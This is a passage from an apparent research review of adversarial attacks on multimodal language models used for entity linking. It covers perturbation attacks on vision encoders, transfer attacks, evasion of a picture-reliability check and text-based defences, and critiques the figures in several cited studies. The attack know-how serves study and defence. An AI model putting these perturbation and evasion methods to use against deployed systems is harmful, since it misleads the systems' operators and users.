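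On the original, unshuffled pictures, removing both the reliability check and the generator lowered RA-MMEA's accuracy from 84.9% to 68.2%. The reduced version still beat the best earlier method trained under the same conditions (54.3%), so much of RA-MMEA's lead must come from other parts of its design. Adding the two components to other systems is a fairer test of their contribution. They raised accuracy from 41.7% to 50.6% for MEAformer and from 47.1% to 50.1% for RICEA.

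Li and colleagues also report that the check flagged 75.24%, 74.87% and 75.08% of the shuffled pictures at the three levels, and they take this as evidence that it can identify wrong pictures. But the printed formula suggests that the check would flag correct pictures at almost exactly the same rate. The division makes the relevances for each of the four kinds of data add up to exactly 1, so each kind gets a weight of one quarter and the model flags every picture with a probability of 75%.

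The code may compute the sums differently from the printed formula. Some of the flags also look sensible, such as those on a seating diagram for the European Parliament and a nearly blank image for the compact disc. But Li and colleagues don't report how often the check flags pictures they had left in place, which would settle whether the flags are random. Even random flags could produce the robustness they observed, because a model that discards three quarters of its pictures during training learns to rely on the other data and then uses a wrong picture only a quarter of the time.

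An attacker could still get past a check that works as intended. The check should catch a picture of a beaver attached to a politician's entry, because the picture clashes with everything else in the entry. But a portrait of another politician from the same country and period would fit most of the relations and attributes, so the check would be unlikely to reject it. Random shuffling seldom produces such a close match.

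An attacker who has the model's weights could also keep the right photograph and perturb it so that its vector moves towards the wrong entity while its reliability weight stays high. The check relies on the same CLIP vector that the perturbation changes, so it isn't independent evidence about the picture. The attacker could instead lower the weight of a correct picture so that the model ignores it, which would do less harm if the remaining data were good. Li and colleagues tested none of these attacks.

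### Changed layouts

Web pages can change while every element stays sharp and correctly labelled. *GUI-Perturbed* used 390 steps from saved web pages and rendered each page in four versions: the original, one with a new style and reordered buttons, one at 70% zoom and one with smaller text. Each step had a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'".

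Two of the three models tested are derived from the third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training on roughly 50 billion tokens of interface data, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with reinforcement learning that rewards clicks on the right element. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Direct: original | Direct: 70% zoom | Relational: original | Relational: 70% zoom |
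|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Specialised training made UI-TARS-1.5 better at following direct instructions, which name an element, but ten points worse at following relational ones, which describe its position. A benchmark with only direct instructions would have shown only the improvement. *GUI-Perturbed* suggests that learning to imitate correct answers may weaken spatial reasoning, and that rewarding successful clicks may restore it. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because it has only one model at each stage and both factors differ between stages. Writing out its reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63.3 to 48.7 points, but made GTA1 worse on both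 kinds.

Zooming out made all three models less accurate. *GUI-Perturbed* attributes this to memorised positions, and some of the wrong clicks did land where the target had been at the original scale. Target size may also matter, since a button at 70% zoom covers about half its original area and a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. Fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages didn't help, and using 25,000 examples instead of 6,500 made the results worse. But that training adjusted only 0.042% of the model's weights, so adjusting more of them might help.

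The new style lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.2 for the zoom, but it changed the outcome of almost as many of the 4,680 predictions (698, compared with 726). With the new style, 378 predictions went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average. Someone who could choose the worse of the original and changed versions for every page and instruction would lower accuracy by 8.1 points with the style and 10.4 with the zoom. This is about the weakest attack possible, since it only involves choosing between two harmless-looking designs.

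### Do models signal uncertainty?

A bad picture does less harm if the model signals its uncertainty. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty by sampling ten answers to each question and checking how much they varied. They altered pictures in seven ways, including blur, noise and pixelation, and compared the results with the variation that resampling alone produces on unaltered pictures. Uncertainty rose more often than resampling would explain in 117 of 168 combinations of model, dataset and alteration. Models therefore usually become less consistent when a picture gets worse, but exceptions are common.

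They also used real photographs taken by blind people, 150 poor and 150 clear. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread across different meanings, separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.87, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poor photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so 0.5 is chance.

On three of the models, counting the words in the answer worked better than semantic entropy. For Gemma 4 12B, answer length reached 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.77. The main reason is that models often decline to answer when a photograph is poor. Gemma declined for 71% of the poor photographs and 3% of the clear ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 46% and 2%. A plain refusal is a better warning to the user than a hidden score, but some uncertainty measures that seem to work may be detecting refusals.

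Asking a model whether its own answer is true can be misleading. On Gemma, this measure had an AUROC of 0.29, meaning that the model usually expressed more confidence on the poor photographs. Refusals may explain this too, because the model can correctly rate "the picture is too blurry to tell" as true.

Predicting errors is harder than recognising poor images. Wang, Chen and colleagues altered computer-generated scenes and looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused such errors on 40.9% of questions about objects' attributes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Increased uncertainty was statistically significantly associated with these errors in only 693 of 1,902 settings, and the median AUROC was 0.60.

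The signal may be stronger in a model's internal states than in its answers. Vo and colleagues trained small classifiers on these states to predict, before the model began its answer, whether it would fail to recognise the entity or fail to recall the fact. Choosing a remedy based on that prediction raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. The remedies included naming the entity, supplying facts and repairing the image, so the gain doesn't measure how well the classifiers detect a degraded image.

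Neither group tested adversarial perturbations, which could make these signals fail. Blur removes evidence, so a model's guesses tend to scatter, but a transfer attack that makes a boat resemble a cat adds evidence for the wrong answer. If the model then answers "cat" every time, its semantic entropy is as low as possible. Entity linking can also suppress refusals. In the 2025 benchmark, models were instructed to reply with a candidate's index, which left them no way to report that the picture was unclear.

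## Why small image changes have large effects

Random noise with a budget of 8/255 has almost no effect on most image models, but a computed perturbation with the same budget can change the answer. Since the budget is the same, the pattern of the changes must make the difference. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why these patterns work, which are mostly compatible because they concern different steps between the pixels and the answer.

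### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the simplest possible image model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the perturbation changes value i by δᵢ and that value has the weight wᵢ, the score changes by

Σ wᵢ δᵢ

If each value can change by at most ε, this sum is largest when every value changes by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum is then ε · m · n, where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

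An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one value moves the score by at most about 0.00003, but changing all of them together can move it by 0.031 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of values, here about 388, so it is about 0.012.

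If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows an apple, a model that starts out 90% sure drops to about 7% under the aligned changes and to 89.9% under the random ones. An attacker needs less than 4 steps out of 255 to lower the model's confidence to 50%.

Many non-linear classifiers show the same gap. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that if the boundaries between classes are flat enough, random noise has to be about √d times as large as an adversarial perturbation to change the answer, where d is the number of input values. An attacker limited to a randomly chosen 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only about 10 times as large as the smallest one that works with all of them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that most networks used in practice fail under random noise only when it is very large.

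Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which is equivalent to a single PGD step of size ε. On a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s and 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Here ε was a quarter of the pixel range, so the changes were visible, though people can still read such digits. The attack also worked on deeper networks. It caused an error rate of 89.4% in a network trained on all ten digits, and it changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

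In a control experiment, training the digit network on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes left its error under attack at 86% to 90%, while training it on adversarial images cut the error to 17.9%. This is consistent with random changes mostly canceling out in the sum. They barely move the score, so the network has little to learn from them.

### Where real networks depart from the sum

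*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which the one-step attack caused 63% to 69% errors as the budget ε ranged from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. In a linear model, the shift is proportional to the budget, so the same increase in ε would raise the shift in the example above from 1.2 to 18.9, and almost every picture would be misclassified at the larger value. The gradient at the original picture evidently becomes a poor guide farther from that picture, which is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

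Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how far networks depart from linearity between an image and its adversarial version. The networks they studied consist of many linear pieces, so they could calculate exactly where a straight line through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. They followed the line from each image to its one-step adversarial version on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250% on average.

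They conclude that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The finding does rule out the idea that a network behaves like one linear function between a picture and its adversarial version. The basic arithmetic is harder to dismiss, because an attack works as long as the slopes along the way add up to a harmful change, even if they vary a great deal.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along these lines than ordinary ones. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear function can be robust if its slopes are small. In the worked example, reducing the weights from 0.001 to 0.0001 would cut the aligned shift from 4.7 to 0.47. The size of the slopes therefore seems to matter more than linearity, though Sotoudeh and Thakur leave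 open whether flatness causes robustness or results from it.

Larger images are not necessarily easier to attack. An image of 448 by 448 pixels has four times as many values, so the aligned shift would be 18.9 if the weights stayed the same size. But a larger copy of a photograph spreads the same content over more pixels, and a model that gave each value a quarter of the weight would produce the same score and be exactly as vulnerable as before. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a rival account in which the boundary between two classes is tilted so that it passes close to the data.

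### Predictive patterns that people do not see

The sum shows how a pattern of tiny changes can have a large effect, but not why training would make a model sensitive to such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the patterns are useful for predicting the label. Training rewards a classifier for using any predictive signal, whether or not a person could see it.

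They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

The shape of an animal's ears would probably help a model recognize a cat even after a small perturbation to the image. A faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of cats would also help, but a small perturbation could erase or reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call features like this texture non-robust.

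To test whether such features exist, they slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this for a whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
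|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the strictest test because it gives every dog image the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would associate dog shapes with that label and misclassify ordinary pictures. The new network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, so it must have learned much of what it knew from the perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

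This account may also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar pictures tend to find the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those pictures.

### Objections to the feature account

*Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment on the relabelling experiment, shows that a perturbation towards "cat" can add a little visible cat-like content, which could explain some of the accuracy with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the fixed relabelling rule controls for this. Their reply seems right, because any leaked shapes would have to outweigh the intact dog.

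Another objection is that some adversarial perturbations use no features of the data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. A network trained on relabelled pictures of this kind learns nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues measured accuracy of 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about the level of guessing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a model vulnerable.

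Successful perturbations seem less likely to exploit a quirk of a single network as the perturbation budget grows. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting points, then measured how much each successful perturbation changed the copies' average output. They compared this change with the typical difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes. At 1/255, 64.3% of the perturbations changed the average by less than a tenth of that difference, which means they exploited a quirk of the one network under attack. The share was 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

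Most attacks on MLLMs use budgets of 8/255 or more, and at those budgets nearly all the perturbations in this test also affected the other copies. That fits the steep rise in transfer to commercial models that Yuan and colleagues found between 4/255 and 16/255. But the thresholds come from small CIFAR-10 images and may differ for photographs. The measure also treats an effect on other copies as a sign of a feature, so it can't independently show that features cause transfer. A separate check helps with this problem. The perturbations that fooled only one network mostly stopped working after small crops, rotations and colour changes, while ordinary ones kept working.

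These two weaknesses respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, cut the share of single-network quirks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the features themselves harder to attack. With or without it, changing the copies' predictions took an average budget of 0.013, or about 3/255, compared with 0.051 for a network trained on adversarial images.

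In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful non-robust features are, describing them as shortcuts that suit one way of training. They built one CIFAR-10 training set with only the robust features of an adversarially trained classifier and another with only the non-robust features of an ordinary one. They then trained networks on each set using other methods, including contrastive learning, which gives altered versions of the same picture similar vectors. With non-robust features, the contrastive network reached 43% of the accuracy it got from natural pictures, compared with 79% for robust features. Across the four training methods, the lowest figure for non-robust features was 31%.

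This matters for entity linking because CLIP learned contrastively from captions, not from class labels. The invisible patterns that help a network classify ten kinds of object may be useless to CLIP. Li, Wang and colleagues don't rule out that CLIP has such patterns of its own, because they extracted all of theirs from networks trained on labels. The success of transfer attacks computed on CLIP encoders suggests that image-text models share some of these patterns.

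The division into robust and non-robust features may also be too simple. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes accidental patterns in a dataset from small patterns that look meaningless alone but are part of something visible, as a patch of fur texture is part of an animal. If many non-robust features are of the second kind, a model could not stop using them without losing some information about the object.

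### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation applies the idea of many small contributions inside the network. A network's internal vectors often have to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which picks out 1,000 ImageNet classes from vectors of 512 numbers. There is no way to give each of 1,000 features a direction at right angles to all the others, so they overlap. The network's reading of feature j is then

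aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ is its direction. In a natural picture, only a few features are active, so the second term stays small. An attacker can produce combinations that natural pictures never contain. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "tomato" by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "tomato", as much as a fully active tomato feature would add.

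This would explain why perturbations look like noise, because the 200 features don't have to be related to tomatoes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the idea with three experiments on toy models and ResNet-18, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. The evidence for image-text models is indirect. CLIP's embeddings usually have between 512 and 1,024 dimensions, while an encyclopedia has millions of entries, so the vectors for different entities must overlap. It is unknown how much this overlap contributes to attacks on entity linking.

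### The vision encoder as an entry point

Many MLLMs have used the same few vision encoders. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) lists LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL among the models built on CLIP vision encoders. It studies a visible attack that places misleading words in the picture. CLIP's encoder doesn't fully separate what an object looks like from what the writing on it means, and a model that relies on the encoder can have the same problem.

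Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested how much damage an attacker can do through the encoder alone. The untargeted attack pushed the embedding of an ImageNet picture away from its original value, and the targeted attack pulled it towards that of another picture chosen at random. Each attack ran for 50 steps on 1,000 pictures or pairs. The limits on the perturbation were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 of the pixel range, or about 13, 26 and 51 intensity levels out of 255. The table gives the success rates.

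| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Untargeted: 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Targeted: 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |

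The untargeted attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, including FastVLM, where the encoder has only 125 million of the 7.8 billion parameters. Attacking the encoder takes little compute because it is such a small part of the model. On Qwen2.5-VL, making an adversarial image using only the encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The encoder's size is a poor guide to the model's vulnerability, though, because the model depends on the encoder for all its information about the picture, however small the encoder is.

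The untargeted rates are probably somewhat inflated. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, compared one-sentence descriptions of the original and altered pictures and decided whether they differed in meaning. Zini and colleagues don't report how often it would find a difference between two descriptions of the same unaltered picture, or between descriptions of a picture with and without random noise of the same size as the alteration. But such differences would have to be very common to explain away rates above 93%.

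Moving an embedding away from its original value is much easier than moving it to a chosen one. Almost any large change ruins the description, while a targeted attack has to reproduce enough of another image's embedding for the language model to describe that image. The 2% success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision doesn't establish that this model is hard to steer, since nobody adapted the attack to the model after the attack failed.

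The search may also have been weak. Quadrupling the budget made almost no difference on three of the four models. The attack is described as an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the gradient's sign, but the printed algorithm multiplies the step size by the gradient itself. If the code does the same, the changes may often have been too small to reach the larger limits, and the targeted rates would underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

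### How much the language model decides

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Corrupted but Correct* that whether an attack succeeds depends largely on the language model, not the encoder. They tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 200 COCO photographs with the caption "A coconut." They attacked the encoder alone first, then the whole model, with a budget of 16/255. The model's own descriptions included the word "coconut" for only 38 of the photographs.

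At each layer, they then ranked the word among the 152,064 entries in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the model's internal vectors indicated it. Where the image vectors enter the language model, the attack had raised the word's rank by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 susceptible photographs and 3,619 for a sample of the resistant ones. At the last layer, the word still ranked 3,754 places higher than on the unaltered photographs for the susceptible group, but 1,580 places lower for the resistant group. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts the encoder to a similar degree in both groups, and that the language model then amplifies the false signal in the susceptible photographs and suppresses it in the resistant ones.

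The reversal in the resistant group is interesting, but the rest of the argument is weaker. A photograph counted as resistant if the first stage of the attack, against the encoder, ended with a high loss. The groups therefore differed at the encoder by definition, and the improvement there was more than 50% larger for the susceptible photographs. It is also hard to describe the effect in the susceptible group as amplification, because the word's advantage shrank as it passed through the language model.

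One of their other measurements looks like an error. After the first word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th among possible next words for all 200 photographs, with and without the attack. A model that captions different photographs differently has to change its predictions after "A" according to the image, so the identical rank suggests that they left the image out of the measurement, although they call the rank a constant of the architecture.

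The study covers one model and one target caption, and it didn't intervene on the layers to test their causal effects. Still, it gives some reason to think that the language model can resist a false signal when the image vectors retain enough of the true one. That would help explain why targeted attacks fail so much more often than untargeted ones. The attack worked on 50% to 67% of trucks and trains but on no birds or beds, and the amount of texture in the photograph did not predict the outcome. If the language model's expectations do protect some pictures, they may protect familiar categories better than particular entities, because the model has less information about those entities.

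### Entities that lie close together

A small error can make a linker pick the wrong entry if two candidates are nearly the same. Suppose a photograph shows one country's supreme court building, and the candidates are that building, a similar court building in another country, and a bridge. Their cosine similarities with the photograph are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.15. An attacker has to close a gap of 0.01 to make the linker pick the other court, compared with 0.15 for the bridge.

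The bridge is not 15 times as hard to reach, however. Because the vectors of the two courts point in almost the same direction, a change to the photograph's vector that raises its similarity to one usually raises its similarity to the other. The distance the photograph's vector u has to move before candidate b overtakes candidate a is

(u · a − u · b) / ‖a − b‖

where all the vectors have length 1. If the two courts have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each other, ‖a − b‖ is √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, and the distance is 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05. If the court and the bridge have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ‖a − b‖ is 1 and the distance is 0.15. The attacker has to turn the photograph's vector by 2.9 degrees to reach the other court and by 8.6 degrees to reach the bridge.

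Similar candidates are therefore easier to confuse only if the encoder also distinguishes them poorly in the photograph. If the correct court had led the other by 0.03 instead of 0.01, the distance would have been 0.15, the same as for the bridge. An encoder that had learned the details of both buildings could well produce that lead, even though their names and descriptions have similar vectors.

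An untargeted attack tends to move an image towards the nearest wrong candidate, even though the attacker hasn't chosen one. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed mathematically that an attack on the usual classification loss moves an image's vector away from the matching text and towards the other texts, each weighted by the exponential of its similarity to the image. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before taking the exponential, so in the example the other court would get about a million times the weight of the bridge.

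This guidance makes the attack stronger. Zheng and colleagues attacked ALBEF, an older image-text model, on the task of deciding whether a picture supports a sentence. Their attack reduced accuracy from 79.9% to 5.7%, while an earlier attack on the image reduced it to 42.7%. The same steering towards wrong candidates could explain why scores on M3EL in the 2025 benchmark were well below chance.

The closeness of the two courts can make a transfer attack harder. They differ only in fine details, such as the number of columns, and the attacker's encoder may represent those details differently from the hidden model's encoder.

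Current models struggle to recognise the exact entity in an image even without an attacker. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B) on 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, which asks for facts about a pictured entity. A language model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and judged that the tested model had mistaken the entity for another in 76.3% of the errors, on average. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models correctly answered 84.9% of the questions on which they had misidentified the entity. Nearly two thirds of all the errors were therefore on questions that the models could answer when given the entity's name.

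The researchers also tested what helps a model recognise an entity. They chose questions the model sometimes got right, took reasoning that had led to a wrong name, and inserted a sentence before the first wrong guess. A sentence giving a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised the rate of correct answers by 13.3 percentage points. A general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1 points. When the sentence was inserted after the wrong guess instead, the detail still raised the rate by 7.2 points, while the description made no clear difference.

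Min and colleagues used only unperturbed pictures, so applying their results to attacks requires inference. If recognition often depends on one small detail, an attacker may need to corrupt only the part of the embedding that represents that detail and could leave the general scene intact. The study's error counts don't show whether the models' wrong guesses were close neighbours of the right entity, though in one of its examples a model mistook one university campus for another.

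## Protection from surrounding text and prompts

An MLLM's prompt may contain enough information for a correct answer even when an attack has corrupted the image vectors. Cui and colleagues proposed this in December 2023 after attacking LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2-T5 and InstructBLIP through their vision encoders.

### Science questions with pictures

On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures, they report that the MLLMs lost 8.10% of their accuracy, while the vision encoders alone lost 99.73%. Averaging the strong attacks in their results table gives almost the same figure for the encoders but 6.0% for the MLLMs. LLaVA, for example, scored 71.6% on unaltered pictures and between 64.8% and 71.3% under the three strong attacks.

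However, the two percentages come from different tasks. The encoders had to match each picture to a caption that LLaVA had written for it, which is the match the attack tried to break. The MLLMs had to answer a science question, and Cui and colleagues note that the text of these questions is often enough to answer them. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that the same version of LLaVA scored 72.2% on ScienceQA with the pictures and 66.5% without them. An attack that made the pictures useless would therefore lower its score by only about six points.

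Accuracy fell much more on tasks that depended more on the image. On VQA V2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, a strong APGD attack cut LLaVA's accuracy from 78.4% to 44.6%.

Cui and colleagues also suggest that a model can resist an attack when the question is about something other than the attacked object. On VQA V2, LLaVA lost the most accuracy on "what" questions about an object's type or colour, and the least on questions beginning with words such as "is" or "has". In one example, it answered correctly when asked whether a photograph of a plane was taken at sunset, but got the plane's colour wrong. The explanation is plausible, but questions beginning with "is" usually have yes-or-no answers, so guessing gets about half of them right. On POPE, where every question is about whether an object is present, strong PGD and APGD left the three models scoring between 52% and 65%,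 not far above chance.

### Descriptions in the prompt

To test the effect of text, Cui and colleagues had LLaVA write a one-sentence description of each object class in COCO. They put the description of the correct class into the prompt and asked each model to name the main object in the picture. Under strong APGD, this raised LLaVA's accuracy from 8.1% to 37.7% and BLIP2-T5's from 2.4% to 98.4%.

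BLIP2-T5's score was higher than the 97.7% it reached with the same descriptions and unaltered pictures. InstructBLIP also did better under strong APGD (89.2%) than under normal APGD (68.7%). Cui and colleagues suspect that these two models ignored the ruined pictures and took their answers from the descriptions. If so, the experiment shows only that a model can name an object from a description of it.

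Their proposed defence, query decomposition, avoids giving the answer away like this because it includes a description of every candidate class. For each picture, they list 20 classes, including the right one. They then ask LLaVA about each class separately, giving its description and asking whether such an object is present, and choose the class with the highest confidence.

Under strong APGD, accuracy was 23.9% on COCO and 27.2% on ImageNet with query decomposition, compared with 8.1% and 4.7% with the plain question. But the plain question allowed a free answer, which Cui and colleagues then matched against all the classes, while query decomposition required a choice among only 20. Query decomposition also raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 28.1% to 90.6%, so much of the gain under attack probably comes from the easier task. A fairer comparison would include the same 20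 options in the plain question.

Query decomposition would suit entity linking, where the system already has a short list of candidates and a description of each. It would need one query per candidate, though these can run in parallel.

### Text in the entity-linking benchmark

In their 2025 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested models with and without a description of the entity. They conclude that text significantly improves robustness. The table compares the accuracy lost in the two settings under the strong Carlini-Wagner attack, in percentage points, with the share of the original accuracy in brackets. It omits WIKIPerson because its results are duplicated.

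| Dataset | Model | Image only: under attack | Loss | Image plus text: under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata-MEL | LLaVA | 37.4% | 24.3 (39%) | 43.9% | 22.7 (34%) |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 27.7% | 35.8 (56%) | 44.8% | 34.0 (43%) |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 41.5% | 33.5 (45%) | 52.2% | 38.9 (43%) |
| Richpedia-MEL | LLaVA | 57.8% | 11.2 (16%) | 63.6% | 19.9 (24%) |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 58.1% | 12.0 (17%) | 68.6% | 16.6 (19%) |
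| | MiniGPT-4 | 58.8% | 15.8 (21%) | 71.9% | 19.0 (21%) |
| WikiDiverse | LLaVA | 51.6% | 20.1 (28%) | 67.5% | 10.6 (14%) |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 54.2% | 19.6 (27%) | 68.6% | 15.2 (18%) |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% | 22.6 (29%) | 69.4% | 15.8 (19%) |
| M3EL | LLaVA | 22.4% | 18.4 (45%) | 30.4% | 16.2 (35%) |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 36.6% | 9.3 (20%) | 41.8% | 26.4 (39%) |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 36.9% | 10.6 (22%) | 52.9% | 27.4 (34%) |

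Text made the models more accurate in general but did not reliably reduce the damage from the attack. It raised accuracy under attack in all 12 cases, by an average of 11.5 points, but it raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by an average of 14.0 points. The attack therefore lowered accuracy slightly more on average with text (21.9 points) than without it (19.4). With text, the loss in points was smaller in six cases and larger in the other six. As a share of accuracy on unaltered pictures, the loss was smaller in eight cases, but the average only fell from about 31% to 28%.

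The clearest evidence that text protects the models comes from WikiDiverse, where all three lost less performance on both measures when given text. The names in that dataset often don't refer to the main object in the picture, so the models may have relied more on the description there.

On M3EL, Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly three times as many points with text as without it, partly because it had fewer points to lose without text. Without text, it started 15.9 points above 30%, the likely score from guessing, and lost 58% of that margin. With text, it started 38.2 points above 30% and lost 69% of the margin. MiniGPT-4 lost 61% of its margin without text and 54% with it, so the M3EL results don't show a consistent effect of text.

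Some results for the older models are hard to explain. On Wikidata-MEL, the attack lowered BLIP's accuracy by only 2.7 points, to 42.7%, when the model had just the image, but by 37.5 points, to 29.8%, when it also had the text description. These systems add the text vector to the image vector, so a perturbation that had little effect with the image alone should not have reduced accuracy so much when text was added. Perhaps Wang and colleagues computed separate perturbations for the two settings. They also praise FLAVA for its stability across all datasets when it has text, but its accuracy on M3EL fell from 61.8% to 31.8%.

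### The missing text-only control

The benchmark doesn't report how often the models would choose the right entity from the text and candidates alone. Without that figure, a model that resists the perturbation can look the same as one that makes little use of the picture. The contribution of a picture is

G = A(picture and text) − A(text only)

where A is accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* uses this difference to measure what a model gains from seeing unaltered pictures, and it could equally be computed for perturbed ones.

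For example, MiniGPT-4 scored 52.2% on Wikidata-MEL with text and a perturbed picture. If it scored 35% from text alone, the perturbed picture would still add 17 points, and the model would have partly resisted the attack. If it scored 52%, the picture would add nothing. If it scored 70%, the picture would be misleading the model, and the best defence would be to delete it. The benchmark's results are compatible with all three cases. They do show that the models used the pictures at least somewhat, because perturbing the pictures changed the models' accuracy.

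Combining the two ScienceQA studies gives a rough version of this control. With unaltered pictures, LLaVA's G was 5.7 points. Subtracting the same text-only score from Cui and colleagues' results gives about 4.8 points under strong Carlini-Wagner, 1.7 under strong APGD and −1.8 under strong PGD. The picture seems to have remained useful under Carlini-Wagner, while PGD removed its entire benefit. The studies' scores for LLaVA on unaltered pictures differ by 0.6 points, so the small negative value may not be real.

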